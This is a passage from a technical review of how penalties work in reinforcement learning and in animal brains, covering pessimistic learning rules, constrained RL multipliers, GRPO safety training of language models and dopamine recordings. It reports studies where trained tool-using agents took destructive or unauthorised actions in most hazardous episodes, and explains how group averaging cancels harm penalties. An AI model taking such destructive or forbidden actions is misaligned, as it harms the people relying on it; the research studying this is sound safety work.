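Ameloot argues for such permanence with an example in which one action gives a reward of +5 for 800 tries in a row, then −10 for the next 800, and so on, while the alternative always gives 1. He simulated an ordinary value learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.25. Its estimate of the first action's value kept changing, and during each run of +5 rewards the learner came to rate that action above the alternative.

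His own algorithm, A-learning, drops the numbers and records only whether something aversive happened. The agent sees features of its situation, such as sensor readings, and starts with a list that pairs each feature with every action it could take. When an action leads to an aversive signal, the agent permanently removes that pairing. It also removes any pairing that leads to a situation with no permitted actions left, so it learns to avoid traps as well as direct harm. Ameloot proves that if some set of pairings would avoid aversive signals forever, the algorithm never removes those pairings.

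The guarantee holds only if such a set exists, and in a noisy world it may not. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a collision once in every thousand harmless movements. After 1,000 movements, there is a 63% chance that the agent has permanently ruled out a safe action, and after 5,000 the chance is over 99%. If every action sometimes triggers a false alarm, the agent will eventually rule them all out. It will also rule out actions that lead to situations where it has no options left.

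Heger's numerical version has a related problem, because it ignores how often the worst outcome occurs. If the warehouse robot has had one collision on each of two routes, it rates the routes as equally bad, even if collisions happen daily on one and once a decade on the other. A very high κ would be less extreme. With κ = 0.99, a loss of 10 has a value of −9.57 if it occurs one time in ten, and −1.66 if it occurs one time in a thousand. The agent still weights the rare loss far more heavily than its average of −0.01 would justify, but it can tell the two apart.

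A designer can also restrict which worst cases the agent considers. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent plans for the worst world in a set of plausible ones. Mahajan and Seymour note that someone has to specify that set, which is difficult if the dangers are poorly understood.

One kind of pessimism does persist when the penalty is certain. An ordinary learner values a situation by the best action available there. In β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Mahajan and Seymour also describe, the agent mixes the best and worst actions:

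value of situation = (1 − β) × best action's value + β × worst action's value

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. If the safe action is worth 1, the harmful one is worth −2 and β is 0.25, the agent values the situation at 0.25 instead of 1. The difference remains after the agent has learned both values perfectly, because the harmful action is still available. The agent therefore tends to avoid places where it could do harm, even if it knows how to behave safely there. Researchers have used this rule to model excessive avoidance in anxious people.

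### Whether people and animals learn this way

Yael Niv and colleagues (2012) asked 16 people to learn by trial and error how much five coloured slot machines paid. Two always paid nothing, one always paid 20 cents, one always paid 40 cents, and the last paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. The 20-cent machine and the uncertain one paid the same on average, so people's preference between them showed their attitude to risk.

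According to Mahajan and Seymour, a model with different learning rates for positive and negative errors explained the choices better than either the ordinary rule or a model in which the value people place on money grows less than proportionally with the amount. People who avoided the uncertain machine tended to learn more from negative errors, and people who sought it out tended to learn more from positive ones.

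The brain recordings from the same experiment are less clear. *Computational parametric mapping of functional neuroimaging data* (2026) compared the ordinary and asymmetric rules using activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to reward prediction errors. The data favoured the asymmetric rule by only 1.5 to 1 in the left nucleus accumbens, and the ordinary rule by about 4.5 to 1 in the right. The experiment may not have been well suited to telling the rules apart in the brain, since both rules converge on the same values for the four machines with fixed payments.

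Shen and colleagues used a harder task, in which 30 people chose how much to invest in an imaginary stock, from 0 to 3 euros, and their choices determined which stocks they saw next. Always investing 2 or 3 euros returned an average of 90 per round of three decisions, while always investing 0 or 1 lost an average of 9.75. Even so, 6 people mostly took the cautious, losing path, and another 7 had no clear preference. The best-fitting model transformed the prediction errors. It improved on the ordinary rule by about 500 points on a measure that balances fit against the number of adjustable settings, compared with 23 points for a model that transformed only the rewards.

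People in this experiment gave losses extra weight, but for most of them a surprise twice as large, good or bad, had less than twice the effect. A designer worried about rare disasters would want the opposite, because an agent that learned this way would respond to a catastrophe less than in proportion to its size.

The dopamine system may keep a set of estimates like the table above. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested this idea with recordings from mice. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the dopamine cells differed in how large a reward had to be before they responded to it as a good surprise, and in how strongly they responded to good surprises relative to bad ones. These two differences were correlated, just as the values in the table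 change with κ, and the researchers could work out the range of rewards from the cells' combined activity.

A cell could respond more strongly to bad surprises without the animal learning more from them, so *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* distinguishes the strength of a cell's response from how fast the value behind it changes. If a pessimistic cell really learns faster from bad surprises, it should respond much less to a second disappointment than to the first, because the value it predicts will already have dropped. So even a pessimistic cell's response should shrink as a bad outcome becomes familiar.

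People may also track risk separately. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to rate cues and the outcomes that followed. Activity in the anterior insula, a region deep in the folds of the cortex, tracked how much the riskiness of an outcome differed from the person's prediction. A person with a separate estimate of risk could avoid uncertain losses without learning more from losses than from gains.

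Niv's and Dabney's experiments used rewards, so their bad surprises were smaller rewards than expected, not injuries. Mahajan and Seymour describe a study closer to real danger, in which mice explored an unfamiliar object that might have been a threat. The researchers modelled each mouse as an agent that judged its options by their worst cases. They reproduced the whole range of behaviour, from brave to timid, by varying what fraction of the worst cases the mouse considered and how dangerous it initially believed the object to be. A timid mouse might therefore give bad outcomes more weight, or it might expect more of them.

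## Constraints that keep count of violations

Unlike most rules that give losses extra weight, constrained reinforcement learning still adds weight when a penalty is certain. The designer measures harm separately from reward and sets a limit on it, and the algorithm keeps raising the weight on harm while the agent exceeds the limit. A violation raises this weight by the same amount whether or not the agent expected it.

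### A weight that rises with each violation

Researchers describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of where each action leads. The constrained version adds a cost, which measures harm, and a limit d on that cost. The aim is to find the policy with

the highest J_R for which J_C ≤ d

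where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total cost. The usual method combines the two into one score:

J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

Here λ is the multiplier, the adjustable weight on harm. The agent changes its behaviour to raise the score, and after each round the algorithm updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η × (violations − limit)

The number η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. If an update would make λ negative, it is set to zero, so the agent never earns a bonus for causing harm.

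In the running example, suppose each harmful action counts as one violation instead of incurring the fixed penalty of 5. The harmful action is then worth 3 − λ and the safe action 1, so the agent prefers the harmful action while λ is below 2. Suppose also that η is 0.5, the limit is 0.1 violations per round, and the agent takes one action per round and knows all the payoffs from the start.

| Round | Action | Violations | λ afterwards |
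|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | harmful | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | harmful | 1 | 1.35 |
| 4 | harmful | 1 | 1.80 |
| 5 | harmful | 1 | 2.25 |
| 6 | safe | 0 | 2.20 |
| 11 | safe | 0 | 1.95 |
| 12 | harmful | 1 | 2.40 |

In this table, the agent correctly expects a reward of 3 and one violation from every harmful act. Each harmful act still adds 0.45 to λ, and after the fifth the agent switches to the safe action.

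A fixed penalty of 5 would have deterred this agent from the start, but only because the gain from harm happens to be small. If the gain rose from 3 to 7, the harmful action would net 2 and the agent would choose it forever. A multiplier would keep climbing and pass 6 in round 14, when the agent would stop, but only after 14 harmful acts. The designer therefore has to decide how much harm is tolerable, but doesn't have to know how tempting the harm will be.

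Like the accumulating rule, the multiplier keeps a running total, but it applies that total equally to every violation. If the penalty is 0.5 for scuffing a shelf and 5 for hitting a worker, the ratio stays at one to ten no matter how often the warehouse robot scuffs a shelf.

The agent needs separate estimates of reward and cost. If it stored only the combined value, 3 − λ, that value would become out of date whenever λ changed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) kept two sets of estimates for this reason in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

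### Why the harm comes back

While the agent behaves safely, it is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 each round. After six safe rounds, λ has dropped from 2.25 to 1.95, and the harmful action looks better again. One harmful act then raises λ to 2.40, nine safe rounds bring it back to 1.95, and the cycle repeats.

The designer allowed an average of 0.1 violations per round. Each violation gives the agent 2 more reward than the safe action, so the best policy under this constraint is to do harm in 10% of rounds. If the violation is an injury, the designer set the limit too high.

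If the limit is zero, λ can rise but never fall, because the number of violations can't be negative. Four harmful acts raise λ to 2, where the two actions tie, and a fifth raises it to 2.5, where it stays however long the agent behaves safely.

The drawback is that accidents also count as violations. If the safe action causes a violation 1% of the time through no fault of the agent, λ rises by an average of 0.005 per round indefinitely. After about 20,000 rounds, λ reaches 100, the safe action's net value falls to zero, and the agent begins to prefer standing still.

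Some algorithms let the multiplier fall even without an allowance for harm. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reduces it by a fixed fraction after every batch of trials with no violations. If the reduction were 1% per batch, a multiplier of 2.5 would drop below 2 after 23 safe batches, and the agent in the example would start causing harm again.

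In larger systems the cycle can also swing far above and below the limit, because an agent with a neural network changes its behaviour gradually. Stooke and colleagues traced the swings to a delay. The multiplier λ adds up past violations, so it peaks just as harm has fallen back to the limit. Because λ is still high, it drives harm well below the limit. λ then falls, and by the time harm climbs back to the limit, λ is too low to hold it there.

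Their remedy comes from the controllers that engineers use in machines such as thermostats. It adds two terms to the running total:

λ = K_I × total excess so far + K_P × current excess + K_D × rise since the last round

The excess is the number of violations minus the limit, and the three K's are fixed weights. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the plain rule. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the weights on the running total, proportional and derivative terms are 0.5, 1 and 2, and violations jump from 0.1 to 0.3 per round. The running total adds only 0.1 to λ, while the proportional term adds 0.2 and the derivative term adds 0.4, so λ rises by 0.7. When violations return to 0.1, the proportional and derivative terms fall to zero. The derivative term counts only increases, so it never rewards the agent for a recent drop in harm.

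Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals in an arena full of hazards. The plain rule oscillated or overshot in most environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the robots still earned high rewards. Raising η alone also steadied the violations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less. The derivative term prevented overshoot.

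These terms wouldn't help the agent in the table, because it switches all at once. With K_P at 1, it switches to the safe action after three harmful acts instead of five, but λ then drops from 2.25 to 1.2 in a single round and the harm returns immediately. Even for an agent that changes gradually, damping holds violations near the limit but doesn't push them below it.

### How a group average can cancel a penalty

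In the training of language models, an expected penalty really can vanish. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The group average serves as the baseline. This saves the cost of training a second network to predict how well the model usually does.

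Suppose the model writes four answers with task rewards of 3, 3, 2 and 4, and a harmful answer gets a penalty of 5. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group average, before the division.

| Answer | Task reward | No penalties | All four penalised | Third answer clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | +2.75 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 | −0.25 |

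If all four answers are harmful, their rewards are −2, −2, −3 and −1, and the average is −2. The penalty lowers every reward and the average by 5, so it cancels when the average is subtracted. The model learns to write more answers like the fourth, just as it would with no penalty. If the third answer is clean, its reward is 2, the average is −0.75, and the penalty no longer cancels. The clean answer then gets the largest advantage, even though it did worst on the task.

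Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), who study penalties for long answers in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, prove the general rule that a penalty added to the reward affects the advantage only through its difference from the group's average penalty.

Subtracting the same baseline from every action leaves the average update intact, and this remains roughly true over many groups if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But the evidence against harm then comes entirely from groups that contain both clean and harmful answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability of such a group as

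1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is the chance that an answer is safe and G is the number of answers. If the model answers safely 1% of the time, a group of four is mixed about 4% of the time, a group of eight about 8%, and a group of 32 about 27%. The model learns least about the penalty on the prompts where it is most reliably harmful.

This happens often in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful requests and scored each answer only as safe or unsafe, all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout the training of agents that operate phone apps, and tended to become more common. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) suggests that identical rewards also explain why a GRPO run learned only after the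 researchers enlarged the set of prompts, although they didn't measure how many of its groups had identical rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation also causes a problem in mixed groups. A larger penalty increases the standard deviation too, so the division cancels most of the increase. If only the fourth answer in the table is harmful, its advantage after the division is −1.68 with a penalty of 5 and −1.73 with a penalty of 50. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *TAP* that as the penalty grows, the advantage of a single violation in a group of G answers approaches −√(G − 1), which is −1.73 for a group of four.

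Researchers tested larger penalties on three open-weight models that carried out office tasks with software tools. Acting directly usually worked, but in about 12% of episodes a hidden hazard made it destructive. Checking first prevented the damage but slightly reduced the reward. When the hazard was present, the untrained models caused harm in 79% to 92% of episodes, and after GRPO training all three did so in at least 99%.

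Dong and colleagues had designed the tasks so that acting directly earned more on average, so at the original penalty GRPO was reinforcing the behaviour that their reward favoured. Even with a penalty eight times as large, which might have made checking more rewarding, the models caused harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous episodes, still more than with no training. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but all three models show the same pattern.

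### Standardising reward and harm separately

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) added multipliers to GRPO. Safe RLHF (Josef Dai and colleagues, 2023) had already applied constraints to language models by maximising reward subject to limits on safety costs, but it came before GRPO.

The obvious way to combine the two methods is to subtract each multiplier times its violations from the reward and then standardise the result within the group. Girgis and colleagues prove that each signal then has an effective weight of

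λ × spread of that signal / spread of the combined score

where "spread" means the standard deviation within the group. The multiplier therefore no longer controls the weight by itself.

Rare violations therefore count for less than common ones. Suppose two constraints have equal multipliers, and in a group of 16 answers, one breaks the first constraint and eight break the second. The spreads are 0.24 and 0.5, so the common violation has about twice the effective weight of the rare one. If the rare violation is a collision and the common one is a scuffed shelf, the collision should have the greater weight.

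The constraints also interfere with each other. Suppose the reward contributes a spread of 1 to the combined score and two unrelated constraints contribute 0.5 each. The combined spread is 1.22, and each constraint has an effective weight of 0.41. If the algorithm quadruples the first constraint's multiplier, the combined spread rises to 2.29 and the second constraint's weight falls by almost half, to 0.22, even though its own multiplier hasn't changed.

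The remedy that Girgis and colleagues propose is to standardise the reward and each type of violation separately, and only then combine them:

advantage = λ_R × standardised reward − sum of (λ × standardised violation)

They also make λ_R and the other multipliers add up to 1, so raising one still takes weight from the rest. But the spread of the combined score no longer distorts the weights.

They first compared the two versions in a ten-by-ten gridworld, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit on each violation rate was 1%. Standardising separately made training more stable over five runs and let both rates rise to the limit. Combining first pushed both rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small, and produced a weaker final policy. In a related test with fixed weights, a weight of just 0.01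 on lava nearly eliminated contact with it. The remedy, standardising separately, therefore produced more violations here than the simpler method of combining first, because it followed the designer's limit more closely and that limit allowed some harm.

In the driving experiment, the error was in the opposite direction. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes and asked it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction at least 99% of the time. When the signals were combined before standardisation, the multiplier for the drivable area climbed almost to its maximum, but the model still left the area too often and kept improving its progress along the route. The algorithm counted the violations correctly, but the count had little influence on the driving. With separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000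 steps, and when collisions increased around step 2,500, their multiplier rose in response.

Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics problems, where a wrong answer counted as a violation and shorter answers earned more reward. The table includes PPO-Lagrangian, an older constrained method that learns its baseline with a separate network.

| Result | Combined first | Standardised separately | PPO-Lagrangian |
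|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: stayed on drivable area | 88.7% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
| Driving: no at-fault collision | 95.5% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Driving: overall score, ordinary scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving: overall score, recovery scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Mathematics: correct, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics: correct, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
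| Mathematics: correct, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

The driving figures for compliance come from ordinary scenes. In the recovery scenes, the car starts out of position and has to correct itself.

Standardising separately beat combining first on every row. PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better in the recovery scenes and with the largest mathematics model, and clearly better at avoiding collisions. None of the methods reached 99% on the drivable area. Standardising separately makes the multipliers work as intended more often, but a model can still miss its limits by a wide margin.

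Dong and colleagues tested constrained GRPO on rare, hidden harm, with less encouraging results. On the office tasks, the constrained models still caused harm in 97% to 99% of hazardous episodes. They describe the method as staying close to ordinary GRPO, but the results were more mixed on a second benchmark, about unauthorised actions. There, adding the constraint to GRPO cut harm from 86% to 72% in one model and from 99% to 68% in another, but raised it from 86% to 91% in the third. The runs lasted only 20 or 40 training steps, so the multipliers may not have had time to rise.

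The paper's method, TAP, gives extra weight to the worst answers in each group. For the single violation in the four-answer example, it changes the advantage from −1.68 to −2.84. On the office tasks, TAP reduced harm in all three models compared with before training, but the rates remained high, at 57% to 82% of hazardous episodes.

TAP standardises rewards, which includes dividing them by their spread, before it gives bad answers extra weight. During training, a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike and their rewards move closer together. Without standardisation, the extra weight shrinks along with the differences between rewards. When Dong and colleagues left this step out, one model caused harm in 99.6% of hazardous episodes instead of 57%. However, dividing by the spread also means that a designer can't strengthen a penalty by making it larger.

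### When every answer violates the constraint

Standardising separately doesn't help if every answer in the group is harmful. All four answers then have one violation each, so the average is one, the standardised violation is zero for all of them, and the multiplier has no effect. The table applies the formula of Girgis and colleagues to the four answers from before, with a low multiplier and a high one.

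| Answer | All harmful, λ = 0.1 | All harmful, λ = 0.9 | Third clean, λ = 0.1 | Third clean, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.52 |
| 3 | −1.27 | −0.14 | −1.10 | +1.42 |
| 4 | +1.27 | +0.14 | +1.22 | −0.38 |

When every answer in a group is harmful, the multiplier keeps rising because violations are counted before any averaging. The weights add up to 1, so a high multiplier leaves little weight on the task reward. The model then almost stops learning to write better harmful answers, but it still gets no push towards safe ones. Once a safe answer appears, the model would learn to avoid it at a multiplier of 0.1, because of its low task reward, but would strongly favour it at 0.9.

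Chen and colleagues' results fit this. They tried GDPO, an earlier method that also standardises each part of the reward separately, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's average safety error, which combines harmful answers with needless refusals, was 16.1% with GDPO and 15.5% with ordinary GRPO.

Training can also make the harm more varied. Developers often add a small bonus for diverse answers, to encourage exploration, and a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If all the answers are equally harmful, only these two terms influence training. Chen and colleagues prove that the model then spreads its probability more evenly over the harmful answers. If it originally chose between two of them 80% and 20% of the time and the two terms have equal weight, it ends up at 67% and 33%. In their experiments, unsafe answers to difficult prompts stayed common and became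 more diverse in meaning.

One response is to apply the penalty after the standardisation, where the group average can't remove it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) replaces the performance advantage of any violating run with a fixed negative number, so good work elsewhere in the run can't make up for the violation. Rownak and colleagues subtract a penalty from the standardised advantage. They tested this on a hybrid vehicle's controller, which had to finish a drive of 3,605 steps with its battery near a target charge. Their controller did so in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian.

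When every sampled answer in a group is harmful, a fixed penalty of this kind makes all of them less likely. Whether this leads to safer answers depends on what else the model might write. If it never writes a safe answer, the updates cancel on average, for the same reason that a uniform baseline has no effect. If it writes a safe answer 1% of the time, the updates slowly shift probability towards safe answers. Rownak and colleagues prove that their penalty separates good runs from bad ones only for groups that contain at least one of each.

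A finer measure of harm can help when every answer breaks a rule, because some may break it worse than others. If the penalty for the third answer's harm is 2 instead of 5, the four rewards are −2, −2, 0 and −1, and the third answer gets the highest advantage. The model can then move towards milder violations before it has produced an answer that doesn't break the rule. Rownak and colleagues measure how severe a violation is, while Girgis and colleagues record only whether one occurred.

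The more direct solution is to train the model on safe answers. Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, alongside GRPO. When they added this to a version that already concentrated on the most contrasting answers in each group, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%, and the average safety error fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10% to 14%, but two further changes brought them down to about 1%.

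*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises the specific action that breaks a rule and rewards the action that satisfies it, keeping these signals separate from the task reward. Training starts with a few scripted demonstrations of rule-following, because a model can't learn to prefer behaviour it never tries. On tasks that involved typing commands into a real computer system, agents trained with the penalty made 0.66 destructive or otherwise forbidden moves per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on task success alone. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would interfere with a more capable agent's work.

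Li and Shi also trained agents on the penalty with no task reward. Task success fell to zero in every run, because the surest way to avoid a forbidden action is to do nothing.

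## Which aversive signals in the brain fade and which do not

Some aversive signals in the brain shrink once an animal expects the unpleasant event, while others shrink only with repetition or hardly at all. Neuroscientists found this by recording brain activity in mice and rats during electric shocks, air puffs and loud noise.

The animals in these recordings couldn't prevent the unpleasant events, so the events weren't strictly penalties. The recordings show how a brain responds to expected harm, but not how it responds to harm that follows from the animal's own choice. The closest recording of a response to self-caused harm is from people who lied for money.

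### Separating prediction from repetition

Suppose a tone comes before every shock, and the brain's response to the shock falls from 10 units to 4 over twenty trials. The response may have fallen because the animal learned that the tone predicts the shock, or because it habituated to repeated shocks, which would have happened without the tone.

To test whether prediction or repetition reduced the response, researchers can occasionally give the trained animal a shock without the tone. The response should rise back towards 10 if prediction had reduced it, but stay near 4 if repetition had. Comparing shocks with and without the tone also guards against a sensor that weakens during the session, since that would lower the readings for both.

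A response that doesn't fall can be just as hard to interpret. If no cue comes before the shocks, the animal can't tell exactly when the next one will come, so even a pure prediction-error signal could stay large.

### Signals that shrink when the animal expects harm

The clearest case of an aversive signal fading once the event is predicted comes from the tail of the striatum, the rear end of a large structure deep in the brain. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, recorded the activity of dopamine-releasing nerve endings there in 13 male mice. They made the nerve endings produce a protein that brightens with activity, and measured the light through an optical fibre. On the first day the mice heard a tone alone. On the second they heard it five times, each time with a foot shock, and on the third they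 heard it alone again.

The first shock evoked a strong response, and the fifth evoked a weaker one. The tone evoked no response at first, but the response to it grew over the five pairings as the mice began to freeze when they heard it. Temporal-difference learning predicts this shift from the harm back to its earliest reliable warning.

Zafiri and colleagues then gave trained mice unannounced shocks, which evoked a larger response at nine recording sites than shocks that followed the tone. Another group of mice received the same number of tones and shocks but never together, and their response to the tone didn't grow. Since these nerve endings can also release other chemicals, the researchers repeated the main experiment in eight mice with a sensor for dopamine itself and found the same pattern. Five shocks are too few to tell whether the response to expected shocks would eventually disappear.

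The signal lacks one part of a full prediction error. When Zafiri and colleagues randomly omitted the shock in half of the trials, the nerve endings showed no significant response to its absence. An ordinary learner uses the absence of an expected penalty to raise a value again after the penalty stops. An animal could learn to fear a tone from a signal that responds only to unexpected harm, but it couldn't use that signal to learn that the tone had become safe.

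Other cells may signal that an expected unpleasant event did not happen. Zafiri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some midbrain dopamine neurons responded to such omissions. This would resemble the learning rules that weight good and bad surprises differently, except that different cells would signal the two kinds of surprise.

By contrast, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, another part of the midbrain, mostly fire less in response to harm. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, recorded 176 neurons there and identified 72 of them, from 14 mice, as dopamine neurons. They engineered the mice so that blue light made only dopamine neurons fire, then checked which of the recorded neurons responded to the light, whereas earlier studies had often guessed a neuron's type from the shape and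 timing of its electrical impulses.

The mice learned what four odours meant. The first led to water 25% of the time, the second to an air puff 75% of the time, and the third to nothing. The fourth led to water 25% of the time and to a puff the other 75%. On average, the neurons fired more after the water odour and less after the puff odour, and their response to the fourth odour was in between. These neurons seem to combine good and bad prospects into one total, as the running example does with a gain of 3 and a penalty of 5.

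Matsumoto and colleagues also gave occasional puffs with no odour beforehand. Across 38 neurons, an unannounced puff suppressed firing more than an announced one. When an announced puff didn't arrive, firing rose slightly. These neurons therefore registered prediction errors in both directions, unlike the nerve endings in the tail of the striatum.

All of this held only when rewards were scarce. In one comparison, the researchers changed only how often the water odour led to water, from 20% of the time in some sessions to 90% in others. All 12 neurons recorded with few rewards fired less after the puff odour, but only 11 of the 17 recorded with many rewards did so consistently. With many rewards, the average response to the puff odour no longer differed from the response to the neutral odour, because a brief burst of firing in the first fifth of a second offset the later dip. The dip alone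 distinguished the two odours in only 35% of the neurons, compared with 75% when rewards were scarce.

So an aversive signal can be lost for a reason unrelated to repetition or prediction. But the mice still narrowed their eyes before the puff in both kinds of session, so the puff still affected their behaviour when the average activity of these neurons no longer distinguished it.

The effect of rewards may also explain an older disagreement. Fiorillo reported in 2013 that dopamine neurons in monkeys responded to air puffs much as they did to neutral events, whether or not the monkey expected the puff, and concluded that these neurons do not signal unpleasantness. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards had hidden the neurons' response to unpleasantness in earlier experiments. A designer who wanted to copy such a signal would have to test it where rewards are plentiful, since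 a harmful shortcut is also likely to be rewarded there.

### Signals that prediction does not reduce

Hegedüs, Király and colleagues (2024), in *Parvalbumin-expressing basal forebrain neurons mediate learning from negative experience*, found a response that declined with repetition but not with prediction. They recorded 36 neurons in four mice, all containing parvalbumin, a protein that researchers use to tell types of neuron apart. The neurons were in the basal forebrain, a region on the underside of the front of the brain. Air puffs activated 27 of them.

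The mice heard one of two tones before each outcome. The first tone led to water 80% of the time and a puff 10% of the time, and the second led to water 25% of the time and a puff 65% of the time. A puff was therefore surprising after the first tone but fairly likely after the second.

If a puff counts as 1 and the water is ignored, the prediction error would be 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 for a surprising puff and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 for a likely one. A response that tracked this error should therefore be more than two and a half times as large for the surprising puff. Hegedüs and colleagues found no effect of surprise on the response. The mice licked more in anticipation after the tone that usually brought water, so they had learned the difference between the tones.

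The response to puffs shrank between the first and second halves of a session but was still present in late trials. This looks like habituation, though habituation would also require the response to recover after a rest. The cells' background firing rate also changed between the two halves, so some of the decline may reflect a general drift in their activity rather than a change in how they respond to puffs.

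The cells also responded to foot shocks and the smell of a fox from the first encounter, so they weren't just detecting air on the skin. In the same region and task, cells that contain a different protein, somatostatin, did respond according to what the mouse expected, so signals that depend on prediction can evidently exist alongside signals that don't.

The nucleus accumbens responds to prediction errors about reward, so it is a natural place to look for prediction errors about harm. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value*, Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues (2022) used fine electrodes to measure dopamine concentration in the core of the nucleus accumbens, the inner of its two main parts. They recorded from 16 rats while a five-second tone preceded six seconds of loud white noise.

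Dopamine fell during the noise from the first trial, and the drop was no smaller after 30 pairings with the warning tone. From about the fifth trial, the tone also began to lower dopamine. This response to the tone was added to the response to the noise, whereas in the tail of the striatum it replaced it. The drop during the noise was also stable across days 1, 5 and 9 of training.

Dopamine fell no further during an unannounced noise than during an announced one. If it were tracking prediction error, the unannounced noise would have caused a larger drop. Dopamine did take longer to recover after the unannounced noise.

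The drop was also the same size at every volume from 70 to 96 decibels in the six rats that Goedhoop and colleagues tested this way. Yet rats avoided louder noise more. They spent less time looking for food in a part of the arena where the noise was louder, and when choosing between levers that both delivered food, they avoided a lever that added 96 decibels of noise more than one that added 70. Their avoidance was as strong in a second round of sessions as in the first.

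This dopamine signal persists, but it would make a poor penalty because it tracks how long the noise lasts rather than how bad it is. A warehouse robot that measured harm this way would receive the same penalty for scuffing a shelf as for hitting a worker if both collisions lasted equally long.

Individual cells in the accumbens core can also respond steadily to repeated harm. In *Nucleus accumbens core single cell ensembles bidirectionally respond to experienced versus observed aversive events*, Dinckol, Wenger and colleagues (2023) watched 250 of these cells through miniature microscopes while mice received 17 foot shocks. The shocks made 56% of the cells more active and 12% less active. The average response to the seventeenth shock was about the same as to the first.

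These shocks came without a warning tone, at intervals of 10, 15 or 20 seconds, so the mice couldn't time the next one exactly. The steady response is therefore evidence against habituation over 17 shocks, but a warning might still have reduced it. The evidence is also weaker than the number of cells suggests, because the behavioural analysis covered four mice and cells from the same mouse are not independent.

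A day later, the same mice watched another mouse receive 17 shocks. Their response was much weaker, and only 17.9% of the 396 cells detected that day became more active. But this response, too, was as large for the last shock as for the first. This is the only one of the animal experiments in which the harm fell on another animal. The observers hadn't caused it, though, so the result doesn't show whether an animal's response to harming another would last.

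| Signal | Recorded from | Smaller after repetition? | Smaller when expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine nerve endings, tail of striatum (Zafiri and colleagues) | 13 mice | Yes, over 5 shocks | Yes |
| Dopamine neurons, ventral tegmental area (Matsumoto and colleagues) | 38 neurons | – | Yes, when rewards were scarce |
| Parvalbumin cells, basal forebrain (Hegedüs and colleagues) | 36 cells, 4 mice | Yes, within a session | No |
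| Dopamine level, accumbens core (Goedhoop and colleagues) | 16 rats | No, over 30 noises | No, but recovery was faster |
| Cells in accumbens core (Dinckol and colleagues) | 250 cells | No, over 17 shocks | – |

A dash means that we can't answer the question from the results described above. The experiments differ in species, method and type of harm, so we can't be sure that the differences between rows are due to the brain region. Even two ways of measuring dopamine may disagree because, as Goedhoop and colleagues note, nerve endings may be able to release dopamine independently of what the cell body is doing.

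### What a lasting signal might do

The learning rule gives a reason to expect both kinds of signal, because the brain needs a record of the outcome as well as the expectation to calculate a prediction error. If the record of the outcome shrank as the animal came to expect the harm, the penalty would fade. Cells that respond equally to surprising and expected air puffs could supply the outcome, and cells that respond less to expected ones could carry the error.

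If the parvalbumin cells supply the outcome, a decline in their response is more worrying than a decline in an error signal, because the penalty itself would be shrinking. The size of the decline would then matter, because a penalty that fades far enough stops deterring harm.

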